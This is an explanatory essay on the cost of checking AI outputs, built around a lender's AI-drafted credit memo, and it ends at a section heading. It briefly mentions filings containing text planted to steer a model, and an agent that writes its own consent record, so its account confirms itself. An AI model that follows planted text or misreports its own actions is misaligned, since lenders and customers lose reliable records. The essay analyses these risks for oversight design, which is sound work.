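# The cost of verifying AI outputs, and whether system design can remove it

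## What it means to verify an AI output, and to remove the cost

People now use large language models, programs that answer requests by generating text, to write software, prove theorems, summarise contracts and draft reports. Before anyone can rely on the result, a person or another program has to establish that it is right. *Verification cost* is the human time, expertise, computing, waiting and reference answers this requires, plus the repair of any errors found. It often exceeds the cost of producing the output. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a cost to automate that falls exponentially and a cost to verify that stays high because it depends on human time and experience.

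One response to that gap is to check more carefully. Another response is that the checking is a symptom of poor design, so a differently built system would do without it, and more oversight only works around the flaw without fixing it. Whether that is right depends largely on what "checking" and "do without" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

The need to check AI outputs starts with how models learn. Training fits a model to a very large body of text, which works well for spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but not for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday, where a wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed that even error-free training text leads to such mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of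 birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. They argue that later training leaves many of the errors in place because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

The problem persists in current models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the best model answers 79% of questions correctly. Its net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers, implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of such errors across all inputs. The proof is a limited obstacle in practice, because a lender needs correct answers about only a few filings, and a system may contain other parts besides the model.

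### A lender's credit memo

A lender deciding on a loan to a company usually wants a credit memo, which sets out the borrower's finances and recommends for or against the loan. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists drafting these memos among the uses of generative AI in commercial lending. Suppose a lender's system drafts a memo from the borrower's published filings. It copies the borrower's debt ($90 million) and annual earnings ($30 million), computes that debt is 3.0 times earnings, and applies the lender's rule that debt may not exceed 3.5 times earnings. It also gives a judgement that the borrower will probably keep up its payments, because its largest customers have signed long contracts.

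For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos on 30 companies, then split the memos into 77,272 financial claims and compared each with official filings. The filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent. But 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim, and a credit committee relies on the whole memo.

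Each memo had about 54 claims, so if errors occurred independently, roughly half the memos or more would have contained at least one. Fewer did, so the errors evidently cluster. Clustering saves a reviewer work only if the reviewer can tell which memos to open. The *review share* is the fraction of outputs a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors within a stated tolerance, and *residual error* is the error that remains after all checking.

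### Four questions a check can answer

"Is the memo right?" can mean at least four things.

Checking **whether the output is true** requires *ground truth*, the correct answer, known independently of the system being checked. An analyst can check the borrower's debt against the filing. To check the judgement that the borrower will pay, the analyst has to wait years, until the company has repaid or defaulted.

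**Does the output meet a stated condition?** A *specification* is an exact statement of what an output must satisfy to be acceptable, and a *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output against it. For example, "The printed ratio equals debt divided by earnings and is at most 3.5" is a specification that a few lines of code can check. Many real requirements can't be checked this way. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) contrasts a rule that a firm must keep its logs for twenty-four months, which code can settle, with a rule that a disclosure must be adequate, which code can't.

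**Did the claimed computation produce the output?** A lender that rents a model over the internet sees only the answer, and the provider could quietly run a smaller model than the one it advertises. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys a cryptographic remedy, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a provider show that a particular model produced an output from a particular input without revealing the model. Such a proof is a *certificate*, extra information delivered with an answer that makes its correctness quick to check. Checking takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing the proof took close to 15 minutes for a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model in one system, though the survey also lists a company's much faster figure of 53 tokens (word fragments) a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. The proof shows only that the computation was correct, so it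 would still be valid if the genuine model misread the filing. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (2026) makes the same point about attestation, a guarantee that nobody has tampered with a computation.

**Did the rules permit the action?** This question matters once a system can act as well as write, for example by emailing the borrower or releasing funds. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) distinguish two questions that engineers often conflate. Whether an action stays within budget and touches only permitted files has a yes or no answer. Whether it does what the user wanted can only be estimated, they argue, because nobody has a formal definition of intent. In their example, a software assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's software then demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric ID, so a monitor correctly halts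 the process, and the tenant loses the deposit.

An ordinary error can leave a memo passing some of these checks and failing others. Suppose the filing lists amounts in thousands and the model copies them as millions. Debt and earnings are now both a thousand times too large, but their ratio is still 3.0 and still under the limit. The advertised model did the work, and no action broke a rule. The memo therefore passes three kinds of check even though both of its main figures are wrong. Luo and colleagues list confusion over units as one of the four error patterns they found in their memos.

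All four questions concern a single output, whereas evaluating a model yields a rate across many outputs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required a correct answer on all sixteen attempts at a family, four for each variant, the average fell to 85.8%. Figures like these help a lender choose a model and decide how many memos to inspect, but they cannot show which memo is wrong. In regulated work this is a legal problem as well as a practical one because, as Rhodes points out, a firm has to show that each specific recommendation satisfied the rule for the account in question, and showing general suitability is not enough.

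The model is also only one part of the lender's system. Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems with tests, permissions and review screens. Many failures that look like the model's start elsewhere in the system.

### Architecture and oversight effort

*Architecture* means how engineers put a system together: its components, what each may do, and what they can guarantee before any particular output exists. An example is a template in which ordinary code, not a model, fills in the debt figure from the filing's data. *Oversight effort* is the work people or machines do to check outputs after the system has produced them, such as an analyst rereading every memo. This work recurs as the system is used.

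A system could include a checking program that must recompute every ratio in a memo before the system releases it. The program is part of the build, and it also runs on every memo.

Compiler engineers have dealt with this case for years. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can silently turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, presented a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the original program prescribes. Leroy also described how engineers can leave the compiler unproved and instead prove a separate validator that compares the compiler's input and output after every run. Discarding whatever the validator rejects gives guarantees as strong as those of a proved compiler.

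A built-in checker is therefore architecture as far as the guarantee goes, but it still takes time on every run. Proving the optimisation itself correct removes that recurring check, but does not guarantee a faster run. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, had an AI coding agent write the same three compiler optimisations once with such a proof and once with a check after each run. In the checked versions, checking took longer than optimising and producing the certificate. On one small test program, the proved version of an optimisation took about a third of the checked version's total time. On the heaviest program, it took nearly ten times as long as the checked version, which Rinard attributes to slower algorithms that the agent had chosen because they were easier to prove correct.

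It makes sense to count the checker partly as architecture and partly as oversight effort. The rule that no memo goes out unless the checker accepts it, and any proof that the checker is sound, are architecture. They are a *fixed cost*, which the lender pays once for the system. Each run of the checker is oversight effort by a machine and a *marginal cost*, which the lender pays again for every further memo. That cost may be a tiny fraction of a cent, but somebody has to measure it, along with the cost of handling rejected memos.

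Making verification part of a system's architecture does not by itself remove the cost. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes an architectural verification layer for AI agents, consisting of gates, which are ordinary program logic, and judges, which are further model calls. In a small pilot, the gates made eight of nine corrections at no marginal cost, whereas each judge requires another model call. Afoud and Wu also caution that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness", since gates catch only the errors their programmers thought to check for.

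### What "eliminating" the cost can mean

In the strongest sense, removing the cost of verification means making the check unnecessary. A system is *correct by construction* with respect to a property if it cannot produce outputs that violate that property. For example, when code copies the debt figure into the memo directly from the filing's data, nobody has to check that figure for transcription errors. Someone still has to tell the code which year's figure to copy, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the memo.

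A recurring cost can also become a one-time cost. In *Decidable By Construction*, Haynes (2026) promises this for certain mathematical properties of AI models by replacing checks on every request with checks at design time. One-time costs can be large. In Rinard's comparison, the proved optimisations took roughly 8 to 20 times as much of the coding agent's working time as the checked ones, or about four times as much counting work on the shared checker.

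Often the cost of verification moves to another person, stage or machine. With zero-knowledge proofs, the customer's check takes little computation because the provider does the demanding part. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports a project, running from application code down to a processor design, in which no human reviewed the proofs and people gave their attention to the statements, designs and rulings instead. Moving the cost can reduce the total work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that a scientific author structures an argument once, while every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it, so a little more work by the author may save readers a great deal. Moving the cost can also just transfer a loss to someone else, as with the tenant's deposit.

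Finally, people can skip the check and accept the risk. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, a report on the work of Catalini, Hui and Wu, Murray notes that companies often ship AI-written code that nobody has fully reviewed. Accepting the risk may be reasonable for a paragraph of industry background in a memo. The burden then shifts from checking the output to dealing with any errors left in it, and it falls on whoever relied on the output.

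Under any of these a vendor could truthfully report that the lender's review hours had fallen to zero.

### The argument for elimination, in four premises

The general case for removing verification cost by design needs four things to be true.

1. People can write down exactly what makes an output acceptable.
2. Engineers can build the system so that every output meets that statement or fails a nearly free check.
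3. Inputs and surroundings match what the design assumes.
4. The guarantee survives changes to the system.

If all four premises hold, nobody has to inspect outputs one by one. The premises can hold for one line of a memo and fail for the next, so the argument has to be made separately for each property. "What the cost consists of" and "How the cost grows as a system is used more" establish how much there is to eliminate, but don't test the premises. "What architecture can and cannot remove" considers all four premises together.

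Premise 1, the exact statement, was already the weak point a decade ago. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) called for a way to design AI systems that are correct by construction, and assumed in a parenthesis that someone would first solve the specification problem. Rhodes gives some idea of how much exact statements can cover in lending. Of 73 conditions in the rules of a deployed credit agent, a fixed check could settle 49, another 20 mixed checkable and judgement elements, and 4 depended entirely on judgement. Models could not reliably sort them. If the mixed conditions are counted as judgement, the four models in the main test labelled between 29% and 71% of the judgement conditions as checkable. The section "Machine-checked proofs and the statements people must still read" examines whether a formal statement captures what people meant by it, and "Using another model as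 the checker" examines what is left when no exact statement exists.

Three sections bear on premise 2. "Guarantees established before the system runs" covers cases where bad outputs cannot occur, and "Answers that are cheaper to check than to find" covers checks that take almost no effort. "Citations, stated confidence and refusal to answer" covers whether signals attached to ordinary prose can serve a similar purpose. Even an exact checker can reject correct work. Leroy notes that no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so a sound validator must reject whatever it cannot establish. Rinard's checker rejected correct results at first, and each repair required updating the proof that the checker was sound.

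Premise 3 can fail even when every component works as designed. A borrower may restate last year's accounts, or a filing may contain text planted to steer the model. The problem can also be in the system's own records. One rule in Rhodes's credit agent forbids marking a customer's consent as logged unless the customer has explicitly consented. Looking up the consent field would only confirm the agent's own account, because the agent writes that field itself. "Confining a model within fixed rules and permissions" tests this premise.

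The sections on guarantees before the system runs and on machine-checked proofs test premise 4. Lenders change their rules and providers replace their models. In Rinard's experiment, changes to a proved optimisation broke the existing proofs and led to further repairs, whereas comparable changes to a checked one usually went through almost immediately. But such repairs now take far less work. The most demanding of Rinard's three proved optimisations took the coding agent under ten hours of working time, in a field where verified compilers used to take people several years. Hickey's project took one researcher five weeks. These results remove much of the old objection that proof takes too much work. They do less to support premise 1, because the lender must still decide what an acceptable memo is before anyone can prove that the system produces one.

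## What the cost consists of

An analyst has to check a memo before the lender's credit committee sees it. If the memo has as many financial claims as the investment memos Luo and colleagues studied, there are about 54 to check. For each one, the analyst has to find the matching passage in the filing, confirm that its year and units are right, and judge whether the memo presents it fairly. Someone writing the memo by hand would have read those passages anyway.

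People also have a weaker grasp of a draft they read than of one they wrote themselves. Karen Feigh's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read. Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, adds that people tend to believe text that is easy to read, and language models produce such text whether or not the facts are right. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort. That would be consistent with effort shifting from writing to checking, though other explanations are possible.

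The analyst also has to decide when to stop checking. A writer usually knows when a memo is finished, but a reviewer doesn't know whether it contains an error, or where and in what form. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because nothing in the memo would prompt anyone to look for them. All 54 figures can match the filing while the memo leaves out a lawsuit that could bankrupt the borrower.

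Some of the checking needs scarce expertise. A trainee can match debt figures, but judging whether the customer contracts will hold up takes someone who has seen loans go bad. Feigh argues that the burden of checking grows when AI helps people produce work they couldn't evaluate themselves, and cites a study in which seeing the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Even an expert who judges that the borrower will pay has to wait years to find out whether that was right.

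Finding an error creates more work. If the analyst corrects the debt figure, the ratio changes, and perhaps the recommendation too, so someone has to recheck both. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found when the fix took more work.

The cost also includes documenting why an output was trusted. A lender may have to show an auditor why it relied on the memo, which can take work even when the memo is right. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a poll of finance professionals by Sage, an accounting software company. Of those polled, 26% said that working out how a model had reached its conclusions, so that they could explain them to others, used up more than a quarter of the productivity gain they had expected. Another 22% said it used up more than half. Among finance leaders, 71% said they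 would veto a tool that was 99% accurate if it couldn't produce a readable reasoning trace for every decision, so a more accurate system would not remove this part of the cost for them.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. Feigh calls this a "responsibility-authority double bind", David Woods's 1985 term for a situation in which the automation makes the practical decisions while a person remains responsible for them.

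### Wage, delay and experience

Catalini and colleagues combine several of these parts in one formula:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The wage is what the reviewer's time would be worth in its best other use. Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the true outcome, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Experience is the practice and context a reviewer has built up by doing this kind of work.

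Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole delay, even though nobody spends five years reviewing a loan, because they treat the delay as a period of liability. An error may go undetected during that time, and the reviewer remains responsible for it. Experience shortens the effective delay because an expert can often anticipate how a loan will turn out.

But experience also raises wages. If a senior credit officer has twice a junior's experience and earns twice as much, the two effects cancel and the check costs the same. If the senior officer earns three times as much, the check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this possibility a "verification cost disease".

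The formula has no term for how often the AI is wrong, or for repairs. The cost of a failure is reflected in a separate quantity, the verification budget, which is the most anyone would pay to check a given task. In the model, handing a task to AI is safe only if the AI does it for less than a person's wage and a person can check it for less than the budget. When only the first condition holds, the task falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have an incentive to use the output unchecked. The memo's debt figure is safe by this test, but its judgement about repayment probably isn't, because AI writes it in seconds and nobody can confirm it for years.

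Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification will stay a human bottleneck partly because of how they define it. In their model, once a check becomes measurable, as when software passes an automated test, it counts as execution instead of verification. So when the lender writes code to recompute the debt ratio, that check becomes execution. Because verification then still includes only the checks people have to do, no amount of automated checking could show that it had stopped being human.

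The definition doesn't settle how much work is left over, or whether it will grow. Catalini and colleagues predict that it will grow, partly because automating junior work removes the practice through which people become expert reviewers. They also say it could shrink, because experts who check outputs create records that developers can later use to automate the same judgement. The model's formula is assumed, not estimated from data, so it can't show which of these effects is larger.

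### When a check is worth its cost

The missing error rate matters a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that checking a memo takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Fixing a caught error takes 30 minutes, and a missed error costs the lender the equivalent of 600 minutes of work.

Let *p* be the share of memos that contain an error. Without a check, the average loss is 600*p* minutes per memo. The check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Each error caught takes 30 minutes to repair and each error missed loses 600, so the average with a check is 15 + 144*p* minutes. Catching an error saves 570 minutes after the repair, so the check is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 15 / (0.8 × 570), or about 3.3%.

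| Memos with an error | Cost per memo, unchecked | Cost per memo, checked | Cheaper choice | Faulty memos delivered per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 min | 16.4 min | Skip | 10 |
| 3% | 18 min | 19.3 min | Skip | 30 |
| 4% | 24 min | 20.8 min | Check | 8 |
| 10% | 60 min | 29.4 min | Check | 20 |
| 40% | 240 min | 72.6 min | Check | 80 |

The rows for 3% and 4% show that a model with the lower error rate reduces the total cost per memo and makes the check no longer worth doing. The lender saves money, but the committee receives 30 faulty memos per thousand instead of 8, and each memo still carries 18 minutes of expected loss.

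The threshold rises as reviewers catch fewer errors. If they catch only 40%, checking is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 6.6%. The lender also has to know *p* well enough to tell whether it is above the threshold, which requires sampling.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming had a similar rule for incoming parts in manufacturing. A manufacturer should inspect every part if the average share of defective parts is above a threshold, and none if it is below. The threshold is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective part into the assembly. The rule assumes that inspection finds every defect, which would put the threshold in the memo example at 15/570, or 2.6%. It also assumes a stable process, because a threshold is of little use if the defect rate jumps from one side of it to the other.

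Deming is better known for arguing that inspection doesn't create quality. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion platform, applies this to AI. It quotes the third of Deming's fourteen points, "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", and argues that testing and filtering models after training repeats the mistake of factories that hired more inspectors. The essay promotes its author's method for stabilising models but gives no measurements of it.

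The arithmetic supports part of the argument. At a 10% error rate, a perfect reviewer would cut the cost per memo from 29.4 to 18 minutes. Improving the system until only 1% of memos contain an error, and dropping the check, would cut it to 6 minutes. But Deming was talking about factories that make the same part repeatedly. The essay observes that people use AI models with prompts and in settings the developers never imagined, so an error rate measured last month may not hold next month.

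Choosing only between checking everything and checking nothing is also wasteful if a quick look finds many of the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer checking AI drafts, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. It counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Nine lookups covered every line and caught every planted error, so checking everything took 27 minutes and beat checking nothing once more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes out of 600). A single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have.

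From those figures, one lookup is the best choice when the error rate is between about 1.6% and 5.9%. Above that, checking every line is better. These thresholds are rough because the estimates come from 25 faulty drafts at each level of effort. The AI reviewer used partial checks too little, though this made little difference in this task. The result doesn't show how people would behave.

### The reviewer's own interests

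In practice the analyst does the checking and the lender bears most of the loss, although the discussion so far has assigned every cost to the lender. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses what share of tasks to hand to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the results. In the model, more effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker who finds an error redoes the task.

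For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls at a constant rate as the share of tasks delegated increases. The worker therefore does best by delegating everything or nothing, and a small change that reverses the direction of the payoff switches the best choice from one to the other.

In Huang and colleagues' illustrative values, getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker, who succeeds 75% of the time, while the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Suppose that doing a task by hand takes effort equivalent to 1.5 units, and that the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. Delegating then loses 10% of 14, or 1.4 units, on average and saves 1.5, so the worker delegates every task without checking. If the AI's success rate falls to 64%, delegating loses 1.54 units and the worker does every task by hand.

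A worker who is good at spotting errors switches abruptly between working by hand and delegating with a substantial check. In the basic model, people who already delegate gradually reduce their checking to nothing as errors become rarer. The first bit of checking effort is worthwhile only if its cost is less than the error rate, times the net value of redoing a failed task, times the chance that this effort finds the error. People stop checking abruptly only when the check must be done in full or not at all, like the analyst's 15-minute check. In that case, a fall in the error rate from 3.4% to 3.2% is enough to make the analyst stop checking.

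The employer's interests may differ from the worker's. In the same example, a success is worth 26 units to the employer, which bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Unchecked delegation therefore loses the employer 2.6 units and saves it 0.45, even though the worker gains. This conflict arises even though nobody in the model is lazy or mistaken about how good the AI is. Huang and colleagues show that a more capable AI can make things worse, because workers who are poor at spotting errors may stop doing the task themselves. In the model, the employer can reduce the problem by paying workers for checking that it can observe, but this payment adds to the cost of verification.

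### How much time checking takes

The most detailed measurements come from software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

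Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in roughly ten-second segments. On tasks where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, including roughly 11 for review and clean-up. Review and clean-up alone don't explain the slowdown, because the developers also spent less time writing code and more time prompting and idling. The 9% probably understates the time spent checking, since testing and debugging were labelled separately.

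These developers used models from early 2025 on large projects they knew well. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Developers also worked on other things while AI agents ran, which made task times hard to measure. The estimates cover total time, so METR has no newer equivalent of the 9% for review.

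Workplace surveys give larger numbers, and most come from companies that sell software. Accounting Today collects several of them. The newest large one, which rawveg describes in *Botsitting*, covered 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia in December 2025 and January 2026. Glean, which sells workplace AI tools, sponsored it and worked with researchers from several universities.

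| Sponsor | Reported time saved per week | Reported time spent | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxit, executives | 4 h 36 min | 4 h 20 min a week | Validating AI output |
| Foxit, other users | 3 h 36 min | 3 h 50 min a week | Reviewing AI output |
| Glean | 11 h | 6 h 24 min a week | Supplying context, supervising, debugging, cleaning up |
| Workday | 1 to 7 h for 85% of employees | 37% of the time saved | Correcting, clarifying, rewriting |
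| Sage | Not reported | 15 h or more a week for 48% of respondents | Verification activities |

The rows measure different things. Glean's figure includes time spent giving the AI the information it needs, which happens before there is any output to verify. Sage's respondents work in finance, where verification was part of the job long before AI. Questions this different would produce about this wide a range, from under four hours to more than fifteen.

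All of these figures are also guesses by the people doing the work, and the developers in METR's earlier study were wrong even about the direction of the effect. In a May 2026 METR survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they knew about the gap between the estimated and measured effects in the earlier study.

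*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on an online survey from outside the software industry of 38,375 American adults, of whom 20,275 were workers. A third of the workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more, but half of all the hours saved go to 8% of workers. Where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% said their employer now expects more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. If employers have already filled the saved hours with new tasks, workers have to take time from those tasks to check AI outputs.

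Glean's *Work AI Index* reports that workers in organisations that give their AI systems rich context spend 9% less of their AI time on this supporting work. The result favours the kind of product Glean sells, and organisations that supply good context may also differ in other ways. Even if the figure is accurate and context explains all of it, 9% is a modest saving from better design.

Asking users about their own time misses the work they pass on to other people. Accounting Today cites a September 2025 study by BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab, in which 40% of 1,150 American employees had received polished but useless AI-generated work in the previous month. *AI Debt* compares unchecked output to a loan that someone other than the borrower often has to repay. If the analyst skips the check and a committee member spends an hour finding the mistake, the analyst's timesheet shows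 the time saved but not the committee member's hour.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The break-even example assumed that reviewers catch 80% of errors, which may be generous. Huang and colleagues calculated a rate for one clinician from data on 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5%. In their model, that means the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, while checking took 62% as long as reading the case unaided.

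The 9% estimate is fragile because the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case out of 38. The calculation also assumes that the clinician never overruled the AI when it was right. If that happened even once, the clinician must have caught more than 9% of the errors. Still, the estimate shows how low detection can raise the break-even point. With detection at 9%, the lender's 15-minute check would be worthwhile only if more than 28% of memos were wrong.

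People can also get worse at catching an AI's errors as those errors become rarer. Feigh compares checking AI to screening luggage at an airport, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones. In the 2005 experiment behind that comparison, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of memos behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of a model's errors when it makes fewer of them. Feigh adds that a check that finds nothing feels unproductive, so people gradually become less vigilant.

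*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council. Many said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other sources online, but their answers don't show how many mistakes they find. Telling people to check more has had limited success. In a Boston University experiment described by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT writes inaccurate summaries of academic sources and struggles with complex maths. The warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to check them, but the warning about maths had no significant effect on whether they checked the maths.

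### Where a person has to check

In some settings, a person has to check the output however good the system is. A lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its claims rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule predates generative AI and makes no exception for it. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers that competent use of AI requires a degree of independent verification appropriate to the tool and the task. The High Court in London went further in *Ayinde* (2025), holding that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources before relying on it. According to a comment in Law Gazette, the lawyer handling the case is responsible for the output, whether it came from a model or a human researcher. Scientific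 American notes that judges have repeated this point, yet invented citations still appear in court filings.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation instead restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they significantly affect an individual. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the individual can demand that a person step in. This covers someone refused a personal loan, but not the company in the lender's memo, and it requires human involvement only when the individual asks, rather than for every output.

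The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Article 14 prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act's duties for such high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission has sought to postpone them.

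How far design can reduce the work depends on how the duty is worded. If the duty is to make a reasonable inquiry, what counts as reasonable can change with the tool, so a system that links every citation to the original judgment could cut a lawyer's check from an hour to a few minutes. A rule that requires two people to check an output applies even if the system is never wrong, so only a change in the law can remove that work.

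## How the cost grows as a system is used more

If the lender's analyst spends 15 minutes checking each memo, 20 memos a week take 5 hours and 200 take 50, which is more than one person can do. Checking also takes more work when errors become so rare that measuring them requires a large sample, when each output depends on a longer chain of steps, or when the model or its inputs change after somebody has checked them.

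### More outputs, the same reviewers

Review hours grow in proportion to output, but waiting time grows faster. In the simplest queueing model, memos arrive at random for a single reviewer, whose review times vary around an average of 15 minutes. If the reviewer is busy a fraction *u* of the time, the average memo waits 15 × *u* / (1 − *u*) minutes. The wait is an hour when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. With 19% more memos, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the wait is 4 hours 45 minutes. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait, but experienced reviewers take years to train, and Catalini and colleagues expect them to become scarcer.

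Software teams ran into this early. The cost of running AI models fell by a factor of 280 between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures cited by InfoQ (2026), while an experienced engineer still reads code at about the same speed. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how teams build and release software, describes a two-part "verification tax" in its latest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026). Developers spend time reviewing code they don't trust, and the tools give them more code to review.

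DORA treats this tax as part of a temporary dip in productivity that ends as teams learn the tools and automate their tests. Experience may reduce the distrust, but the extra code doesn't go away as teams improve, so that part of the tax will shrink only if automated checks replace some of the reading. The report can't settle whether the tax is temporary, because it is a framework for estimating returns and its calculator relies on assumptions that each company has to adjust. DORA also says the depth and length of the dip are unpredictable.

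DORA's 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI improved throughput, the amount of finished work a team releases, but often reduced stability, meaning that more releases failed or needed rework. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the year's improvements were real but not huge. Higher throughput with lower stability is what one would expect if more code were overwhelming the checks. But the survey compares people who use AI more with people who use it less, and heavy users may differ in other ways, such as being more willing to take risks.

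*Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, describes an analysis of 1,110 free-text answers that Google's software engineers gave in the third quarter of 2025 about how AI had affected their work. Reports of working faster and complaints about the effort of verification both appeared in all ten uses of AI that the researchers identified, from writing code to learning. In code review, the speed and the effort fell to different people, because an author can quickly generate a huge change but a colleague still has to audit every line. The answers come from one company, earlier survey questions may have steered them, and they don't measure how many hours anyone spent.

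InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of code changes Spotify merged each month more than doubled, and that the company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases. If the number of merged changes doubles and reviewers' total hours stay the same, each change gets half as much of their time. The count doesn't show whether review time per change fell at Spotify, or whether changes became smaller and easier to read.

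Counting only merged changes also leaves out the work reviewers put into changes that are never merged. Developers submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues examine before merging it. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that LinearB, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, found that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones. If reviewers open every request, each accepted AI-assisted change takes more than twice as many reviews as an accepted human-written one. The true ratio could be lower, because authors may abandon some requests before anyone looks at them, and developers may give AI different kinds of tasks.

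Jarmak reports a more controlled test of four models on 50 coding tasks. One model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them. Without automated tests to filter the submissions, a reviewer would have to read about 2.3 for each one that worked.

Other surveys are consistent with this, though they didn't measure review directly. In an Atlassian survey covered by InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), 26% of developers said that AI saved them at least ten hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, so some of the work may be moving to the people with the least time to spare. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar pressure in a report by JetBrains, and Sonar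 found a "verification bottleneck" in its own survey of over 1,100 developers, though both companies sell tools to developers.

These figures support the claim that AI adds to the reviewers' load. They don't show whether the load grows in proportion to the code, because they don't include how many minutes reviewers spent on each change or how many changes went through unread.

### Rare errors and large samples

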